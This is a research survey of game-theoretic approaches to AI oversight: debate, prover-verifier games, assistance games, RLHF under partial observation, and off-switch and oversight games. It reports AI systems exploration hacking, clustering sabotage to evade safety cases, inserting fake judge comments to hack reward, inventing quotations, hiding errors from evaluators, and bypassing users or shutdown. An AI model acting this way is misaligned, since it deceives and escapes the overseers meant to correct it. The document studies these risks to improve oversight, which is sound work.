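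The equilibrium theorems do not rule out *exploration hacking*, in which an agent avoids trying a strategy so that training will never reinforce it. This is because the theorems describe the best available play, not the play that training finds. Suppose both debaters know a good counterargument that they would rather people did not learn. If neither ever uses it, training may appear to have converged even though a better strategy was available. Buhl and colleagues suggest continuing to train one debater, Bob, while the other, Alice, is held fixed. If Alice's payoff hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

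Training also has to come very close to the equilibrium. In the theorem for prover-estimator debate, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if no player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(*d*+1) by changing strategy. With ρ = 2, *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each player to be within about five millionths of its best payoff. It seems unlikely that anyone could measure the payoffs of large language models so precisely.

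The judge's systematic errors are a further problem, because they do not average out over training as random errors should. Suppose the judge would wrongly accept a false statement at 10 particular steps out of 1,024. The judge is reliable at 99% of steps, but if Alice knows which ten are the exceptions, she can put her only false statement at one of them and win every time. Debate focuses attention on one disputed point, which may be the one the judge understands least.

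A debater can also mislead without saying anything false in the part that the judge sees. For example, it might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not. Some true claims may also be impossible to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work.

The last part of the safety case assumes that sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose it takes ten, the agent performs 200 actions in each run, and 1% of its actions are bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is below one in 10,000. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and badly throughout the remaining run has the same average error rate. Resetting the agent between runs, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would not prevent this, since the agent could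 choose at random at the start of each run whether to behave badly. The developer therefore needs to limit how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

### Training a prover and a verifier together

In a *prover-verifier game*, developers train a prover to convince a verifier and train the verifier to judge correctly. The game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) has a single prover and resembles checking a written solution to an NP problem. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to make language models' answers easier to follow. *Neural Interactive Proofs* allows longer exchanges and limits both sides to specified sets of strategies, such as those that certain neural networks can carry out. These sets affect which problems have a valid proof system. Even if no prover in the chosen set can fool a verifier, a stronger prover might.

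Even when a good equilibrium exists, training can fail to reach it. Suppose that in the code review example, the AI system can prove that a change is sound, but writing a proof lowers its payoff by 0.05. If the reviewer ignores proofs and rejects everything, the system has no reason to write any, so she receives none. She scores 0.7 and the system gets 0. If she instead commits to approving every change that has a valid proof, the system proves all the sound ones. She then scores 1, and the system averages 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.

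A reviewer who thought about an unexpected proof would probably check it and approve the change, so the first outcome would not hold. A neural network may not check it, because it learns to check proofs only if checking has helped it before. Early in training, when the prover's proofs are poor, the verifier may learn to ignore them, and then the prover has no incentive to improve. The order of training can therefore matter. If the verifier changes slowly enough for the prover to adapt to each change, the result should be closer to the game in which the verifier commits first.

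### Debate in front of human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the experimenters assign the adviser's answer so that it is correct half the time. This is a harsh test of consultancy, since an adviser free to choose its side might be right far more often, but it does show what happens when an adviser is wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

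Earlier results depended largely on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text in question, and selecting more persuasive debaters helped further. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when the debaters had no extra information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

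In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had any information that the judge lacked, apart from what the model had learned in training.

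| What the judges saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But the judges in the first row began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be a return to the average. Their final score was only nine percentage points above that of the consultancy group. The other debate groups also ended above 50%, so the effect is less likely to be only chance.

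Voting worked better than having people discuss a debate in small groups after seeing it, which left their accuracy at about 62%. Confident judges were also more accurate. Among judges who saw a debate on the point in question, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Only 28% of the judges were that confident, so a developer who used only confident verdicts would have to pay for about four judges to get each one.

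*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined the reasons judges gave for their decisions. Judges who relied on physical or material evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small and some cases were easier than others. This fits the theory, in which debate works because it ends at something the judge can check herself.

### Language models as judges

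Developers cannot afford to have people judge every training example, so language models would have to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the same debates and found no consistent benefit. When the models judged without added instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a statistically significant change) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

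Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any voting or discussion rule. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer in 25.8% of discussions, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. Panels of different language models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Variety among the judges therefore seems to matter more than their number, which makes sense if copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes.

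The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap. All four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training with debate

A method that barely helps a judge on a fixed set of answers could still be valuable in training, where the AI system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured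 her, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the baseline, Alice faced the same judge without a critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the right answers. More importantly, accuracy held up as training continued. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, so a developer without the right answers would not have known when to stop training.

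Part of this stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for Alice's solutions. Slower learning would delay the decline but might not prevent it, and it does less to explain the higher peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players also suggest that both had largely stopped improving after about 40% of training, so the debate runs probably had enough time to settle.

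Training did not produce the honest exchange that the theory describes. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but every vote for Alice reduced his reward, so he learned to object to nearly everything. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting her reply helped considerably with this judge, and her accuracy nearly matched the level reached in debates with the standard judge.

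Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because an agent that had learned to aim for wrong answers during earlier training might hide that aim or avoid exploring better answers.

Other recent results are less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in a concurrent study that debate training made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That study used easier problems, most of which the language model could solve from the start. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many attempts instead of training, and found that adding a critic helped but optimising it added little.

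In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. This suggests that a critic can recognise the truth and still fail to get a weak judge to accept it. The problem may be worse outside mathematics, where the judge often has no calculation to check and must decide which of two plausible arguments to believe.

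## Assistants that must learn what the human wants

In the models so far, the AI system has usually known something that the human needed. A person who asks for help also knows something that the system needs, namely what she wants. Developers may make mistakes if they write down an objective for the system to pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving the system the same payoff as the human and having it learn what that payoff is. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

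### One payoff that only the human knows

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game begins with a situation *s* and a parameter θ drawn at random from probabilities that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which describes what she wants. In each round, the human and the assistant see the current situation, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴬ, and observe each other's choice. Both receive the same payoff, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ; θ), and their actions help determine the next situation. Each player tries to maximise the expected total payoff, in which later payoffs may count for less.

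The human teaches and the AI system learns because both gain when the system knows θ, not because this definition requires them to.

In the paper's main example, a user and an AI system make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The user goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI system sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

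If the human ignored the AI system, she would make two of whichever item she preferred. A system that expects this infers that θ is below one half when it sees her make two staples. It does best by acting as though θ were its average estimate, 1/4, so it makes 90 staples.

Now suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the AI system makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, it infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She therefore does better by making one of each, although it is worth 0.02 less on her own turn. The same is true whenever 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

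The AI system cannot do better by changing its responses when she acts this way, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The average payoff is 69.27, compared with 69 if she acts as though she were alone and 69.28 if the system could see θ directly. Her three possible actions therefore convey nearly all the useful information about θ. The gain from teaching is small here because few users are close to indifferent.

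The human's action is also a message, but unlike cheap talk it affects the payoff directly. If she could state θ and be understood, she would not need to give up any payoff to teach it. Teaching through actions matters most when a wish is hard to put into words.

Older methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break this assumption. In their grid navigation simulations, an "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other valuable areas. The learner performed better after the instructive demonstrations.

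### When an aligned assistant hides something

An AI system that reads thousands of files for a user will see much that she does not. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) model a human and an assistant who each see only part of what happens. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's payoff would ever keep information from her.

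Under this definition, an action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the truth could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first.

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 to both of them if CUDA is installed and −2 if not. Without a log, running the experiment would average −0.5, so she doesn't run it and both get 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, and both average 0.5. The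 assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show its failures.

An assistant with private information may need to interfere with what the user observes. Suppose a user asks which versions of CUDA she can install, and three are available. Only one works with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. She has a one in three chance of choosing correctly if the assistant shows her the full list, and is certain to do so if it removes the other two versions. Removing them counts as interference, since anyone could produce the short list from the full one, but every optimal pair of strategies in a game like this requires it.

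A user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies by what a human who knows them can infer. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense. The assistant also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can tell the user which version works. In practice, though, messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them.

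An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user must pick one of two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, but she cares mainly about whether a machine has graphics processors. The assistant will later have to choose between the two kinds of machine for her. If she simply picks the computer she likes better, the assistant learns nothing about that preference. It can learn her preference by making one of the computers look as though it had graphics processors, which counts as interference under both definitions. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if the two can talk freely, or if she uses her choice between the two ordinary computers as a code for her preference about graphics processors, which few people would think of doing.

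Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. But most users do not know the policy, and a user who believed the false label would be deceived in the ordinary sense.

An assistant may also interfere because people make mistakes. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human error, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βu), where *u* is the option's expected payoff and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. With β = 1, she chooses the better of two options 73% of the time if their expected payoffs differ by 1 and 98% of the time if they differ by 4.

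Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. Her assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the right setting and its value, or a short summary, which gives only the right setting. If she sees the summary, she values the right setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. She averages 3.93 with the summary but 3.86 with the manual, because the manual leads her to choose wrongly more often when the right setting is worth only 1. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

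That result depends on the error model. If she chose wrongly 5% of the time regardless of the stakes, she would average 3.8 either way. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that when the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, which amounts to choosing for her. An assistant that completely shares its user's aims could therefore still take decisions away from her if it underestimates her competence.

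This complicates oversight, because someone who sees an AI system shorten a list cannot tell from that alone whether it is helping or manipulating. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they filter information and let users override them.

### Feedback from someone who saw only part of the work

In an assistance game, the AI system's payoff depends on what actually happens. Developers usually train language models differently, by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Evaluators compare outputs, an algorithm fits a payoff function to their choices, and that function supplies the reward in training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results of this training when evaluators see only part of the AI system's work.

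In their framework, the evaluator sees a log of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected payoff under that belief. The fitting procedure assumes she saw each run in full. If a given run always produces the same log, training rewards the AI system for how good its runs *look* to her.

Suppose an AI system has installed some drivers, which is worth 1, and can stop there or install CUDA. If CUDA installs, the total payoff is 11. If it fails, the total is −4, or −9 if the AI system also hid the error message. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean the system stopped, or that it failed and hid the error. The table gives average payoffs when the installation works half the time, for evaluators who put the chance of a hidden failure at 20% or 80% when they see such a log.

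| What the AI system does | True payoff | How it looks to the trusting evaluator (20%) | How it looks to the suspicious evaluator (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The trusting evaluator's feedback trains the AI system to hide errors, and the suspicious evaluator's trains it to log them, which is best.

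However, suspicion is not always safer. If the installation works only one time in five, stopping is actually worth 1 and an openly logged attempt is worth −1. The suspicious evaluator values stopping at −7 and the logged attempt at −1, so her feedback trains the AI system to attempt an installation that will probably fail. The trusting evaluator's feedback still trains it to hide errors. No level of suspicion would train it to stop, because stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, while a concealed attempt also has some chance of visibly succeeding.

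Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, here the truly best policy. A run's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better.
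- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true payoff.

They prove that if the log is fully determined by what happened, and RLHF ranks a suboptimal policy above an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two failures. A policy's apparent payoff equals its true payoff plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation, so a worse policy can look better than the optimal one only if the human overestimates it more or underestimates it less on average.

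An evaluator who knew the AI system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule would avoid the problem, because her impressions would be right on average. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and ask instead whether developers who knew what the evaluator believes after each log could recover the true payoffs, even if her beliefs are inaccurate.

Let *G* be the list of true payoffs for all possible runs, and let *B* be the table of the probabilities she gives to each run after seeing each log. *BG* then lists how good each log looks to her. With enough comparisons, developers can infer *BG* from her choices, up to a constant that affects no decision. But a wrong list *G* + *D* would produce the same choices whenever *BD* = 0. Developers can therefore recover *G* only if *BD* ≠ 0 for every nonzero *D* that comes from assigning a payoff to each step of a run.

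The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI system was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices are consistent with the true payoffs for success, which are 11 in both cases. They are equally consistent with payoffs of 111 with hiding and −89 without, because the average is the same. An AI system trained on the second pair of payoffs would hide errors. In another of the paper's examples, the remaining logs provide enough information to determine all the payoffs.

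When the test is passed, small errors in the developers' account of the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the payoffs they infer. In three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, accounting for these beliefs led to the best policy, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. Real evaluators do not assign probabilities to every detail of a long run, so the paper suggests modelling their expectations about the features they care about.

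### Premises that may fail

Assistance games assume a shared payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that employees have desires of their own, whereas an AI system's misalignment comes only from not knowing the right payoff, because anyone who could describe that payoff could program it in. This seems too optimistic for language models, because developers shape their aims by training and cannot write them in directly. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that training can produce a system that responds to its estimate of what the grader rewards. A user who taught such a system about her tastes would be showing it how to win her approval. The off-switch game is an assistance game about whether an AI system lets a human shut it down. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, cites work that drops this game's assumption of exactly shared payoffs.

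The players must also coordinate on a convention, because the office-supplies game has a second equilibrium with the opposite one. In it, the AI system interprets two paperclips as a request for staples, and the user plays accordingly. This equilibrium earns 68.28 on average, slightly less than the natural one. If the user follows the natural convention and the AI system follows the other, a user who wants only paperclips gets two paperclips and 90 staples, for a payoff of 2 instead of 92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed plan.

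A designer must decide whether the AI system should assume that the human is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who does what is directly best, with a pedagogic one, who acts to inform. It calls an AI system literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human the system assumes. The paper proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal AI system with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic AI system with a literal human. In the office-supplies game, the payoffs are 69.27 and 69 respectively. This suggests that a designer who is unsure should probably assume a literal human.

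The players might instead learn a convention by playing repeatedly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give separate learning procedures for the human and the AI system that need no prior agreement. The human changes her strategy rarely, and the AI system adapts quickly when she does. In the long run, their average payoff is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have given. No efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the human and the AI system share a codebook from the start.

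These are worst-case guarantees, so real pairs may do much better. But they hold only if the human follows a prescribed algorithm and the AI system sees the true payoff after every round. A system that sees only the human's impression of the result faces the problem that Lang and colleagues describe.

The procedures allow the human's wishes to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if the wishes can respond to what the players do. The procedures' guarantees therefore cannot be relied on when an AI system can change what its user wants.

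An assistant must also know how people make mistakes. Someone who prefers staples and always chooses what she likes best behaves exactly like someone who prefers paperclips and always chooses what she likes least. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that behaviour cannot separate a person's values from her way of choosing without further assumptions. If the assistant knows how its partner responds, it can learn more by acting. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that such an assistant can learn the shared payoff efficiently when its own policies strongly affect what happens next.

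### Assistance games at a larger scale

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a working assistant in a version of the building game Minecraft. It answers critics who have long regarded assistance games as impractical, both because planning under uncertainty about a person's goals takes too much computation and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

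An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the assistant and the human then no longer shared a payoff, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the human from building. Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses the predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated builder, the resulting assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

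To address the second objection, they compared eight simulated builders with recordings of five people. Builders trained only to maximise the payoff predicted human actions badly and built much too fast. Those trained only to imitate people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The most useful builders combined imitation with planning.

Real people then tested an assistant that had been trained with one of the combined builders. They needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained to imitate an expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant trained with the combined builder often removed the other misplaced blocks.

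The experiment shows that the computation is feasible for a large set of goals and that a simulated human can be good enough to train with. It does not test the other premises, because the goal never changed, the players could see what had been built, and the game calculated the true payoff exactly. It also does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the researchers did not train a full RLHF assistant for comparison.

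Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, and the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user if the judge could detect it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user never noticed.

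The plan moves the problem of partial observation from the user to the judge. If the judge sees only the conversation, but the assistant also runs commands in the background, the theorem of Lang and colleagues also applies to the judge's verdicts. Hidden tests avoid this problem for the behaviour they cover, but someone has to write them, and they may leave out things the user wants.

Other researchers are trying to help people without first inferring their payoffs. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a list of recent research, includes one project on this and another on training language-model agents to "empower" people. These methods might not need to separate a person's wishes from her mistakes, but the assistant would still have to decide which of her options to expand without knowing what she wants.

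## When the AI system should ask and when the human should check

An AI system that is unsure what its user wants can defer to her, which means letting her decide instead of acting. The extreme case is letting her switch the system off. An AI system seems to have a reason to prevent that, because it can achieve almost no objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system would leave the switch alone.

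### The off-switch argument

The AI system has one action in mind. It can act at once and bypass the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the system off. The argument for waiting has four premises:

- The AI system's payoff is the human's payoff, as in any assistance game.
- The system does not know whether the action is good or bad for her.
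- She does know, and she allows the action only if it is good.
- Waiting costs nothing.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the system waits, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which yields 0.7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that under these premises waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the system information about her payoff, and that information is worth 0.3 here.

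The advantage of waiting depends on each premise. If the system gained 1 from every action it carried out, whatever the action was worth to her, it would get 1 by acting and 0.7 by waiting. If waiting reduced the system's payoff by 0.1, the advantage of waiting over acting would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2.

People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to a human who errs at any rate. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

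0.7(1 − *e*) − 0.3*e* = 0.7 − *e*,

which is more than 0.4 only if *e* is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

The kind of error the human makes also matters. If she allows a bad action, the result is no worse than if the system had acted without asking. The system should therefore always wait for a human who never blocks a good action and blocks at least some bad ones. But if she blocks all the bad actions and more than three in seven of the good ones, the system does better by acting without her.

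The more confident the system is, the more accurate the human has to be:

| Probability that the action is good | Average payoff from acting | Average payoff from waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In this example, the system defers only if the human errs less often than the system expects to err itself. This weakens the argument as a safety measure, because the system may be overconfident. If it believes that its action is good with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.7, it will bypass a human who errs 5% of the time, and the average payoff will be 0.4 instead of 0.65.

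Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, like the Boltzmann-rational user who chose between command settings. With β = 1, she errs 27% of the time on an action worth +1 or −1, which is just low enough for the system to wait if the action is good with probability 0.7. If the action were worth +4 or −4, she would err less than 2% of the time, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

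Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty about payoffs. Wängberg and colleagues list designs that make a system indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off.

### When each side has private information

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI system knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a system with exactly the same payoff as the human may bypass her even if she reasons perfectly.

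In their main example, a user asks an AI system to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI system writes code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
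|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1.0** | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **User has version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the system always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code would be worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user and the system do better if the system runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The payoff is higher because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version, and a user with version 1.0 would refuse it for fear of a crash if the system always asked.

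One might expect a better-informed user to get more deference, but a variant of the example shows the opposite. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the system does best by asking every time. She agrees only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, always asking yields an average of 7/6. But the system can do better by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B, which she refuses only if she has version 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, so the average payoff is 4/3. Her extra information makes this plan possible, and under it the system defers to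 her less often.

Garber and colleagues prove that the extreme cases are simpler. The AI system can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human does not, and it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it does not. Communication can create either situation, so who ends up in control depends on who reports to whom. In the first example, the system could tell the user which code it had written and let her decide, for an average payoff of 2. She could also tell the system her version and let it decide, with the same result.

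Between these extremes, the effects are hard to predict. The AI system can defer less when it is allowed a few more messages or when the human is allowed fewer. If both play optimally, more information or more messages never lower the average payoff. However, a human who ignores what a request implies about the system's information can do worse when she is better informed. A system that shares her payoff could therefore have a reason to keep information from her.

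An overseer therefore cannot measure alignment by counting requests for approval. In these examples, bypassing the user is best for her by definition, because the payoffs are hers. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not express everything a person cares about. If it leaves out her wish to stay in control, for example, she might still reject a plan that maximises it.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

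*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds and penalizes the use of human attention. In each round, a trained AI system, whose behaviour stays fixed, proposes an action. An added control layer then chooses whether to *play*, which carries out the action, or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees. She cannot override a decision to play, so the model fits settings where forced intervention is too slow or costly.

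Their main theorem concerns *Markov potential games*. These games have a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as either player's expected total payoff when that player alone changes strategy. Each player's payoff is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's strategy.

The theorem also requires an *ask-burden assumption*, that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI system switches from asking to playing. Under both conditions, if such a switch in one situation does not lower the system's payoff, it does not lower the human's either. This is because the system's remainder does not depend on its own strategy, so a switch that does not lower its payoff does not lower the potential. The human's remainder does not fall either, by assumption, so her payoff does not fall.

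A single round shows how strict the conditions are. Suppose each player's payoff is the value of the resulting action minus the costs of asking and overseeing. The potential condition then requires a correction to be worth exactly as much to the AI system as to the human, and the ask-burden assumption requires a question to cost the human at least as much as it costs the system. Suppose also that the human is overseeing, a correction is worth 3 to both, and a question costs the system 5 but the human only 1, which violates the ask-burden assumption. If the system plays instead of asking, it avoids a cost of 5 but loses a correction worth 3, so it gains 2. The human avoids a cost of only 1 and loses the same 3, so she is worse off by 2. If the question also cost her 5, she would gain 2 as well.

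The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same payoff, but then the theorem shows little more than that anything that raises the shared payoff raises the human's payoff. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for designers to meet. A designer can choose the reward used in training, but the experiments on reward-seeking suggest that the resulting system may not act on it.

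A weaker guarantee holds when the payoffs are nearly the same. If each player's payoff differs from a shared one by at most κ per round, a switch to playing that benefits the system lowers the human's total payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4, which is 400 times κ. Small differences could therefore matter in long tasks.

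In Overman and Bayati's experiments, both players lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead and a small amount for each question and each act of oversight. They prove that if any pair of strategies is completely safe, one safe pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the pair unsafe. But as in the Lewis signaling game, players with shared aims can still end up in a bad equilibrium. Suppose each player loses 50 from an unsafe action and 0.1 from each question or act of oversight. If the system takes an unsafe action without asking and the human trusts it, each gets −50. If only one of them changes strategy, each gets −50.1, because the action is stopped only when the system asks and the human oversees. If both change, each gets −0.2.

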